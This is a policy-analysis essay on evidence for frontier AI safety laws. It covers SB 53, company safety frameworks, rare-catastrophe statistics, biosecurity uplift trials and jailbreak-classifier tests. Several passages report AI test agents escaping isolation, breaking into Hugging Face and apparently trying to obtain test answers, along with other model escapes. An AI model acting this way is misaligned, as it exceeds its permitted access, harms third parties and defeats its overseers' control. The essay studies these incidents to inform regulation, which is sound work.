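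A comparison with "no rule" is also ambiguous. Without SB 53, the largest developers would still have legal duties in Europe and face ordinary liability law, and many would keep the safety frameworks they had already published. A study that compared SB 53 with a world in which developers took no precautions would overstate the law's effect, because it would include precautions they would have taken anyway.

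### Does an inferred comparison count as evidence?

Gade writes that a policymaker needs "at least some evidence" about the effects of her policy in relation to the alternative. Read literally, this means evidence of any type about how their effects differ, since Gade excludes none. Suppose that a state wants to require developers to keep the weights of their models on computers with no internet connection, and that no state has ever had such a rule. Suppose also that investigators know most people who stole valuable files in the past got in over the internet. This supports the claim that there would be fewer thefts with the rule than without it, so on this reading the state has some comparative evidence.

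A stricter reading is that the state has only a prediction, because evidence is what people observe and a prediction is what they conclude from it. On this view, an official can't use her own conclusion as evidence for itself. Gade's examples give this reading some support. His justice minister has evidence *showing* that fewer people reoffend under policy A than under policy B, and Gade doesn't discuss a policymaker who has only inferred that they would.

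Reasonable inferences about policies also fail often enough to make a strict standard of evidence attractive. In *Evidence*, a collection of her papers, Cartwright describes a nutrition programme in Bangladesh that taught mothers about diet and supplied extra food for their children. It had worked elsewhere, and there was an obvious reason to expect it to work again, but it had little effect. Families often gave the child the extra food instead of the usual meal, which then went to somebody else. Men did the shopping, and in many homes a mother-in-law ran the women's side of the household, so the mothers who had learned about diet didn't decide what their children ate.

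However, the strict reading excludes far too much. If only a tested comparison counted, no new policy could be called evidence-based until some government had adopted it without such evidence. The strict reading would also exclude tested policies when they are used in new places, since a trial shows only that something worked "there, then", as Cartwright puts it. A trial published in 2004 found that a cheap antibiotic reduced deaths among HIV-infected children in Zambia by more than 40%, and United Nations agencies then called for 80% of the children in need to get it by 2010. In most of the places concerned, nobody had compared children who got the antibiotic with children who didn't. Cartwright thinks people are too quick to conclude that what worked in one place will work in others, but if the agencies' evidence didn't count as comparative, almost no policy would be evidence-based.

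Holland's problem also makes it hard to draw the sharp line between tested and untested alternatives that the strict reading needs. Even in a perfect trial, researchers infer what would have happened to the treated patients from what happened to other people. The inference about stolen files requires them to assume much more, but the difference is one of degree.

Casper and colleagues argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically. They point to tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped to delay regulation and protect an industry. Their argument is about when governments should act, so it doesn't settle what "comparative evidence" means. A legislator could adopt the strict reading and still vote for a law, as long as she didn't call it evidence-based. But if voters require laws to be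 evidence-based, a definition that no new law can meet would favour existing rules.

The literal reading has the opposite problem, since a guess is also a claim about relative effects. If a senator's hunch that audits will prevent accidents counts as "some evidence", Gade's first condition excludes nobody who has a hunch. Gade could reply that a transparent senator would have to disclose that it was only a hunch, but while disclosure would help her listeners, it wouldn't make the hunch evidence.

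Cartwright holds that a fact is evidence for a claim only relative to an argument that has the fact as a premise and the claim as its conclusion. Her slogan is "It's not evidence till there's evidence it's evidence." The argument about stolen files differs from the senator's hunch because it has an observed premise (most thieves came in over the internet) and further premises that people can examine, such as that thieves who lost this route would not bribe an employee instead. The hunch has no observed premise, so there is nothing to examine.

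The observed fact must bear on the difference between Y(A) and Y(B). Adding a guess about that difference to some other observed fact does not meet this requirement. The argument "Models can help attackers break into networks, and a reporting law would halve the number of break-ins, so the law would reduce break-ins" is valid and has an observed premise, but only the second premise, which is a guess, supports the claim that the law makes a difference.

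Cartwright's own theory is much more demanding. It requires a good argument to have only true premises and a conclusion that follows from them with certainty, so there can be no evidence for a false claim. Hardly any argument about AI policy could be known to meet that standard, and a legislator can reasonably settle for well-supported premises. Cartwright's warning that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise still applies. The literal reading of Gade is better if the policymaker must be able to state an argument of this kind. An inferred comparison then counts as comparative evidence, but it may be very weak, and it is likely to be weaker the more unobserved steps it contains.

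### Why nobody will observe the difference for catastrophes

After some years of experience, people may be able to compare standards directly by their effect on common harms. They cannot do this for the catastrophes that frontier AI standards mainly concern, because such events are too rare.

Imagine that a standard has been in force for ten years without a catastrophe. If the risk in each year is p, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. A standard way to set an upper limit is to find the risk at which such a quiet run would happen only 5% of the time:

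p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten years without an incident are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a risk as high as about 26% a year. After three such years, the limit is 63%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that when a disaster has not happened in n operations, and n is above 30, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/n. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a disaster may still have a true disaster rate of 3%. By the same rule, it would take about 1,000 years without a disaster to bring the upper limit on an annual risk down to 0.3%.

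The 26% limit does not mean that the risk is 26%, or even that 26% is plausible given everything else people know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper limits as a precaution can backfire in further calculations. For example, an official who assumed a 26% yearly chance of catastrophe could justify almost any rule, however expensive. The paper recommends combining the quiet record with other available information and working with the whole range of plausible risks.

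Upper limits are even less useful for comparing two policies. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the 3/n rule is awkward for comparing interventions because it has no simple equivalent once an event has occurred. Comparing two policies that both have clean records would also be misleading. Ten years without an event under one law give an upper limit of 26%, and three years under another give 63%, but the limits differ only because one law is older.

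To find out whether one policy is safer than another, researchers would have to watch both for long enough to see catastrophes happen less often under one of them. The sample-size formula for comparing two proportions shows how long that would take. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give it as

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

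Here p₁ and p₂ are the annual risks under the two policies, and n is the number of years researchers must observe each one. The figure 1.960 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when the policies are equally safe, and 0.842 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

For a realistic level of risk, one can take the figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and the median expert put the baseline risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That figure covers epidemics with or without any help from AI, so a frontier AI standard could affect only part of it. But suppose generously that a standard halved the whole risk, from 0.3% to 0.15%. Then

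n = 7.85 × (0.002991 + 0.001498) / 0.0015² ≈ 15,700 years

under each policy. The formula is an approximation, but a slightly different one in *Statistical primer*, a guide to such calculations, gives the same answer to the nearest hundred.

In 15,700 years, we would expect about 47 such epidemics under the worse policy and 24 under the better one. Dividing the world into a hundred regions and observing them all at once would not shorten the study much, because each region would have only about a hundredth of the risk and researchers would need about a hundred times as many region-years. However they arrange the study, they need to see roughly 70 epidemics to be reasonably sure that one policy halves the risk.

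Even a larger effect would take too long to detect. The same experts considered a scenario in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% in that case. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. Detecting a drop of that size would still take about 1,800 years of observation under each policy.

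Engineers have faced this difficulty before. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries, which would have taken existing fleets tens or hundreds of years. A company can shorten that time by putting more cars on the road, but a government can't speed up the years it needs to observe a policy. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on machine learning in safety-critical systems, describes how such problems led researchers to Bayesian methods, which start from a stated estimate and revise it as tests, field data and near misses come in.

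Aviation also does without direct measurement. Aircraft designers aim for a catastrophic failure rate below one in a billion flight-hours, and a single aircraft would take about 114,000 years of continuous flight to reach that many hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore describes the figure as a target for the designers' safety argument rather than a rate anyone has confirmed by measurement.

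Policymakers who want comparative evidence about catastrophes will have to measure something more common and draw inferences from it. If a standard cut the number of serious but survivable incidents from 20 a year to 10, and incidents happened independently, a similar calculation shows that about two and a half years under each policy would be enough to detect the change. Policymakers would still have to assume that whatever prevents ordinary incidents also prevents catastrophes. They would also have to take the count from a source that works the same way under both policies, because a law that makes developers report incidents could double the official count while making everyone safer.

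### What can replace a tested alternative

Four kinds of evidence could substitute for the missing comparison. The table orders them by directness, or how closely each comparison matches the policies and outcomes the policymaker is considering.

| Substitute | What people have to go on | What they must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of whole standards | Outcomes under two sets of rules, in different places or years | The places or years were otherwise alike |
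| Trial of one part | Results with and without a single safeguard | The standard leads developers to use the safeguard, and it works as well outside the trial |
| Conditional forecast | Estimates of the outcome if each policy is in force | The forecasters know enough to estimate the difference |
| Analogy | Outcomes under a similar rule in another industry | AI resembles that industry in the ways that made the rule work |

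This ranking differs from medicine's because a more direct comparison can still be a worse one. A legislator may learn less from comparing two states whose laws took effect in different years, if the models changed in between, than from a careful trial of one safeguard. Analogy comes last because it involves a different rule and a different kind of danger, although people have observed its outcomes. Forecasters estimate exactly the difference the policymaker wants to know, but nobody has observed it. A well-documented analogy could easily deserve more weight than a careless forecast.

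The substitutes can also support one another. The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of how access to language models affects people's skill at laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results, and that their estimates moved much closer together once they had also seen one another's. The forecasters also thought an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold improvement in skill, so they expected even a large effect in the laboratory to produce a much smaller change in risk. Anyone using a trial of one safeguard to estimate the effect of a whole standard would have to allow for a similar reduction.

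The table leaves out evidence of a hazard because such evidence helps, at most, to estimate Y(B), how bad things will get under the present rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biosecurity experts, the median expert thought that the yearly risk of a major epidemic would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Both findings help estimate only Y(B). But the experts' estimate that two safeguards would reduce the risk from 1.25% to 0.4% is a comparison, because it covers the outcome both with the safeguards and without them.

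## What record do existing frontier AI rules have so far?

Policymakers would need these substitutes less if they already had results from the existing rules. By December 2026, companies had been publishing safety frameworks for three years, the European duties had applied for sixteen months, and SB 53 had applied for eleven. People have learned something about what companies promise, whether they keep their promises, and what still goes wrong, but much less about whether any of the rules made AI safer than it would otherwise have been.

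### Reviews and grades

Two policy institutes reviewed the American state laws in the autumn of 2026, and both broadly approved. In the Carnegie Endowment's review, Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 "a critical first step". They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They describe the law as an experiment that can offer evidence for federal policy, which is a reasonable hope, but California has yet to collect that evidence. A year after the law passed, some basic choices were still open, including which companies it should apply to and how officials should sort incident reports.

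The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This counts as an inferred comparison because it compares two kinds of policy and anyone can confirm that AI changes fast. But it only gives a reason to expect detailed rules to go out of date, and a disclosure law could stay current without preventing any harm.

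The most systematic measurements so far concern company frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, graded the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one. They took 65 criteria from a risk management model based on practices in aviation, nuclear power and banking. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it never mentioned it, 50% if it dealt with it moderately but left important gaps, and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others checked all 780 scores. The overall grade gave equal weight to how a company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process.

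Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall was therefore in measures that a competitor had already promised. No company committed to a process for finding kinds of risk it had not already listed. On the risk of models escaping their developers' control, most companies described research they hoped to do but few specific protections.

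The paper acknowledges that these scores grade only documents. A company could earn full marks for promising an outside audit and then hire a weak auditor. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual document reporting them. The scores also depend on the graders' criteria. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another scorer, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The paper also discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

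Policymakers need to know whether a better-graded framework makes AI safer. Stelling and colleagues write that moving from the median score to 54% could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Nobody has established that correlation, and events in 2026 gave it no early support. OpenAI had the best score of the twelve companies for identifying risks, partly because it tracked dangers such as models undermining their safeguards as separate categories. In the summer of 2026, its own agents broke into another company's systems. This doesn't show that good frameworks are useless, because the companies with the best frameworks also tend to build the most capable models, which can do more damage when they escape. Similarly, excellent hospitals can have high death rates because they take the sickest patients.

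The grades would be more useful as a baseline, because SaferAI scored the frameworks before SB 53 took effect and keeps its method fixed. Scoring them again could show whether companies made firmer promises once the law required them to publish and follow a framework. Anthropic instead weakened its promises less than two months after the law took effect by dropping its commitment to pause development. The law did not prevent this because it sets no minimum for what a company must promise.

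### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was evaluating the agents' cybersecurity skills and had meant to isolate them from the internet. Citing the state's later complaint, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents got into five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to obtain the answers to a test.

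SB 53 applied to OpenAI at the time of the break-in, but California said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law treats loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days.

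A month later OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of a serious incident, conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information, closely matches the July attack. The request suggests that OpenAI expects to be able to afford the rule, since a company is unlikely to ask for one that it thinks would ruin it. It is weak evidence that the rule would work. Large companies can also gain from rules that smaller competitors find harder to meet.

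In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In a framework published in May, OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI had assessed these models under an older internal framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied.

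If the allegation is correct, the law had been in force for months before anyone publicly pointed out that a leading developer was not following its own framework. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group ARI, had warned that the law lacked a systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In this case, an outside group compared the company's promises with its published documents. Outsiders can do this when there is public evidence of whether a promise was kept, but they could not have checked in the same way whether OpenAI was monitoring its internal tests.

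California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the hack of Hugging Face, using the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, both decades older than frontier AI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI removed safeguards from models it was testing and put the models in an environment with known flaws. It also alleges that OpenAI missed earlier signs of escape and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI replied that the case targeted a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). No court has decided the case yet.

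Two days after the suit, California published recommendations for much stricter rules. The state would set baseline standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their testing environments to justify the recommendations. These incidents are strong evidence of a hazard and of a gap in SB 53, but they don't show that the new powers would close that gap.

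### What one incident can and cannot show

SB 53 was in force when the July attack happened, and nobody knows what would have happened without it. If OpenAI had not been required to publish a framework or protect whistleblowers, it might have run the same tests, or run them more carelessly and with worse results.

SB 53's duty to report critical incidents didn't apply to the attack, so it could not have brought officials in to help stop it. An incident of this kind would turn out much the same with or without the duty as written. This limited comparison supports widening the definition of a critical incident, but it isn't evidence about the law's other parts, which could have changed how OpenAI behaved in ways that left no trace.

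According to Pho's article, Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, thinks Newsom should have chosen the earlier bill. The July attack makes his view more appealing, but it supports him only if SB 1047's requirements would have changed what happened. If OpenAI learned of the attack only from Hugging Face, as the complaint alleges, the required ability to shut the agents down would not have helped until then. More testing would not obviously have helped either, since the agents escaped during a test. The bill's liability provisions might have made OpenAI more careful, although older law already exposed the company to suits like California's. An auditor might have noticed the flaws in the test environment, which is perhaps the best argument for Wiener's view. These are all predictions about a bill that never took effect, and the attack provides evidence for only some of the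 assumptions behind them.

Even without SB 53, California could have investigated OpenAI, sued it and sought penalties, so any comparison of the law with "no rule" should count these powers under "no rule".

### What a real comparison would need

Economists often estimate a law's effect by a method called difference-in-differences. They take the change over time among those the law covers and subtract the change over the same time among those it doesn't:

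effect ≈ (C₁ − C₀) − (U₁ − U₀).

C is the average outcome for covered developers, U is the average for uncovered ones, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after the law.

Suppose that covered developers had 10 incidents each in the year before a law and 14 in the year after, while uncovered developers went from 6 to 13. Incidents rose by 4 under the law, so a simple before-and-after study would make it look harmful. Comparing the two groups after the law would make it look slightly harmful too, with 14 incidents against 13. But incidents at uncovered developers rose by 7, and if covered developers would have had the same rise without the law, they would have reached 17. On that assumption the law prevented three incidents per developer:

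(14 − 10) − (13 − 6) = −3.

The method estimates the outcome nobody can observe, here 17 incidents at covered developers without the law. The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and it can change the result whether that means by the same number or by the same proportion. Incidents at uncovered developers rose by 7, more than doubling. If incidents at covered developers would have risen by the same proportion, they would have reached almost 22, and the law prevented nearly eight. The two readings give similar answers when the underlying trend is gradual, but trends in frontier AI are not, so researchers would have to defend one reading over the other.

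There are too few frontier developers to reliably test a law by comparing the companies it covers with those it doesn't. Suppose researchers had data on twelve companies, as many as SaferAI graded, and a law covered eleven of them. The best result for the law would be that the one uncovered company had the largest rise in incidents. But if the law did nothing and the companies were otherwise alike, that would still happen by chance one time in twelve, or about 8% of the time, which misses the usual 5% standard. With two uncovered companies, a perfect result would meet the standard, because the chance that those two would have the two largest rises is one in 66, or about 1.5%.

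Companies that have frameworks could be compared with developers that don't. Stelling and colleagues list Alibaba and DeepSeek as developers that had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, and name six others that had signed but not yet published. However, DeepSeek lets anyone download its models and cannot see what people do with them on their own computers, so many of its incidents would go unrecorded. The developers also differ in how capable their models are. A group whose models can't yet break out of a test environment will have no breakouts, whatever rules it follows, so it would be of little use for estimating how fast breakouts would have increased at the other companies without their frameworks.

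CSIS found the same four measures recurring in American and foreign legislation, and observed that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that "mirror industrial practice". This makes the laws' effects hard to measure. If a law requires what most companies already do, it may change little even if the practice is very effective. And if companies outside the law adopt the practice too, both groups improve together, and comparing them won't show the improvement. A study could then find that a law had no effect when the practice it required had prevented many accidents. Federal law is likely to make this problem worse. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three state laws let developers meet certain duties by complying with a substantially equivalent federal standard, so any differences between the states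 could disappear.

European rules face the same problem. The Hugging Face attack happened almost a year after the EU's duties began to apply, and the largest developers sell the same models in Europe and America. Anyone who counts the attack against SB 53 could equally count it against the AI Act. Other countries won't soon provide data for a comparison either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, so most of them could not supply a reliable count.

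Researchers can't cleanly compare company behavior before and after SB 53, because companies had frameworks long before the law and knew for three months that it was coming. California's rules may also change soon. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further state laws, one setting up voluntary state-approved auditors and one requiring AI auditors to register from 2029. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so if legislators adopted the November recommendations in 2027, researchers would have only two years of SB 53 in its original form to study.

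### Reporting laws raise the number of incidents seen

Even with enough developers and a good comparison group, researchers would need to count incidents, and laws like SB 53 are meant to change how many incidents people hear about.

California's complaint suggests how large this problem could be. It says that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If these figures are right, the public knew of about a third. If a law then halved the number of incidents and made the company disclose every one, the true number would fall from 80 to 40, but the published number would rise from 27 to 40. The law would have to prevent about two-thirds of all incidents before the published number began to fall.

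A difference-in-differences comparison would not correct this, because uncovered developers would still disclose a third of their incidents while covered developers disclosed all of theirs. The extra disclosures would look like harm caused by the law.

The official figures will also be hard to use because they will be anonymised and aggregated. SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, requires California's Office of Emergency Services to report annually on critical safety incidents from January 1, 2027, and exempts the individual incident reports from the state's public records law. Outsiders will therefore see a statewide total without knowing which developers the incidents came from, and they will have no total from before the law for comparison. Because the definition excludes incidents like the July attack, the first report could show very few incidents even though models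 escaped from tests dozens of times that year.

A better count would come from someone whose record-keeping the law does not affect. Police crime counts can rise because officers record more crime, so criminologists also survey victims. Platforms such as Hugging Face could similarly record attacks by AI agents and, where possible, identify the developer. If the complaint is right, Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did, so platforms can catch attacks that developers miss. Platforms would probably get better at spotting attacks over time, but that would raise the counts for covered and uncovered developers alike, and difference-in-differences would remove most of the distortion. Platforms would not see escapes that never reached them.

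### Can computing power divide the covered from the uncovered?

SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by reward). Researchers like sharp thresholds because they can compare cases just on either side. For example, students who barely pass an exam are much like those who barely fail, so later differences between the two groups can show what effect passing had. Similarly, models just above 10^26 operations ought to resemble models just below it, except that the law covers only those above.

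In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the statement that many used "considerably less" and adds that, according to the company, the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, also counts reinforcement learning. The threshold therefore looks much less useful, because on a plain reading of the law's definition, some of the most capable models in the world are not frontier models.

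Anthropic is very likely still covered by SB 53, which counts a company as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations. Someone replying to the post guesses that Anthropic's largest models crossed that threshold, and Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025. But SB 53 requires a public report at launch only for new frontier models, so a company could release a powerful model below the threshold without one. The law would not cover a developer that reached the frontier without ever training a model above the threshold.

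Very capable models fall on both sides of SB 53's threshold, which makes them easier to compare, but the same company trains both. It uses the same safety framework, staff and test environments for all of them, so any improvement SB 53 brings to these will also protect the smaller models. Outsiders also can't tell which side a model is on, since companies rarely publish how much computing power they used to train it and, by Kaplan's account, public estimates for Claude have usually been too high. Developers also choose how much computing power to use. If some stay below the threshold to avoid the law, they differ from those that don't in their attitude to regulation, which might itself affect their safety.

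Legislators could move the threshold or replace it. Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models, while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. In California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the Department of Technology recommends updates, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. An earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general make them directly, which would have been faster. The World Internet Conference report defines frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed amount of computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies limit themselves partly by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but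 notes that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which teaches models many of their useful skills, such as writing code.

A threshold that follows capability would probably be better regulation, but it would make effects harder to measure because the covered group would keep changing. If California raised its threshold every year, a company could drop out of the group because its competitors had moved ahead, and the average number of incidents among the remaining companies would change although no company had become safer or more dangerous. Researchers could avoid this by choosing their groups at the start and following every company that SB 53 covered on January 1, 2026, even if the definition later changed. Clinical researchers do much the same when they keep patients in their original group after a change of treatment. There would still be only a handful of companies to follow.

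## Can trials of single safeguards count as evidence for a whole standard?

A developer can run the same model with and without a safeguard, and researchers can give an AI model to half of a group of volunteers and withhold it from the rest. The laws are hard to study because there are so few companies to compare, but these experiments compare prompts or people, which are plentiful. However, each experiment tests only one part of a standard, so using its results to support the whole standard requires further argument.

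### The Active Site trial

Most safety frameworks promise safeguards against a model helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site trial, which tested how much models helped with the laboratory work. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

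Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They got objectives but no instructions and had to work out which materials to ask for. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless laboratory virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

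Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the group with models (5.2%) completed all three tasks. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and forecasters had expected the models to help far more. The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that having a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

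### What the trial implies for a rule

The models in the trial had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The internet group therefore shows roughly what people could do if a safeguard blocked all help, and the other group shows what they could do if nothing blocked it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring such help by a ratio, U, which is how well people do with the model divided by how well they do without it. If U is above 1, a perfect block would prevent this share of the successes:

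1 − 1/U.

The share is about 30% at the pooled estimate of 1.42 and about 62% at the top of the range, 2.62. On the main outcome, U was 0.79, so a block would have prevented no successes that the trial could measure. A legislator proposing to restrict this kind of help would have had comparative evidence, but it would have given her little support, and her opponents could have cited it too.

The trial could not have served as proof that the models were harmless. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that, in this field, overlooking a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. They want researchers to test whether an effect lies within stated limits instead of reporting "no significant difference", and they give a fivefold improvement as an example of the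 smallest effect that should cause concern. Judged that way, the trial is quite informative, because its range excludes a fivefold effect, though not a twofold one, for these models and users.

The comparison also overstates the effect of safeguards in one respect. Participants in the internet group had no help from language models, whereas a misuse filter blocks only requests that look dangerous. The models helped most with growing human cells, and a filter would probably allow most questions about that because it is routine work in thousands of laboratories.

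The result may not hold for other models or other people. One of the trial's authors, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), notes that developers launched four new frontier models during it. He thinks researchers should repeat such trials about twice a year, which seems affordable, since this one cost $1.9 million. He adds that it directly tested only one danger, a novice doing laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial with skilled participants would be harder to run, but the trial author writing for METR wants researchers to start piloting one now.

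### Newer results

In November 2026, researchers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND published a reanalysis of the trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They checked the participants' notebooks and found that, of the 56 people with models who had asked for the right pieces of DNA for the assembly task, only 29 had gone on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) completed the task. Many of the others had gone wrong at a step they could have completed on a computer, and the models had often given bad advice. The original data had made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, because they showed only 12 successes among the 56.

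The 29 may have been more careful people in general, so the others might not have reached 41% with better advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If the 2025 models' errors explain part of the original result, that result is weak evidence about the models a legislator would regulate today.

Experiments on computer-based tasks have found larger effects. The review cites a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity.

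*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger Amazon trial, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, with or without an unreleased model. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. Amazon decided in advance that the model would count as giving material help only if it improved scores by a statistically significant margin and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for people starting from scratch and for people revising an earlier plan. The model met these criteria only for radiological attacks. Amazon then retrained it and updated its filters, and in a follow-up test the model no longer met them.

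Amazon's two rounds of testing come close to what a policymaker needs, because they measure what people achieve before and after a company adds safeguards. But nobody carried out the participants' plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked. Amazon was also testing its own product. And a model that falls below the threshold can still give some help.

### Comparing a model with and without its safeguard

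Most tests of safeguards are simpler and measure only whether the model answers. In 2025 Anthropic compared its Claude model with and without constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check what users ask and what the model replies. The success rate of advanced jailbreak attempts was 86% without the filters and 4.4% with them.

The figure of 4.4% counts attempts, but a policymaker cares about attackers, who can try again. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, someone who made twenty would succeed at least once with probability

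1 − 0.956²⁰ ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts aren't independent, because someone whose first ten attempts fail is probably bad at it, and the developer may close their account. The calculation only shows that a very low success rate per attempt doesn't guarantee that few attackers will succeed.

A later test came closer to measuring what a persistent attacker could get. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer version. No single attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, which matters if biologists are to be able to use the model too. In describing this work, Anthropic acknowledged that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

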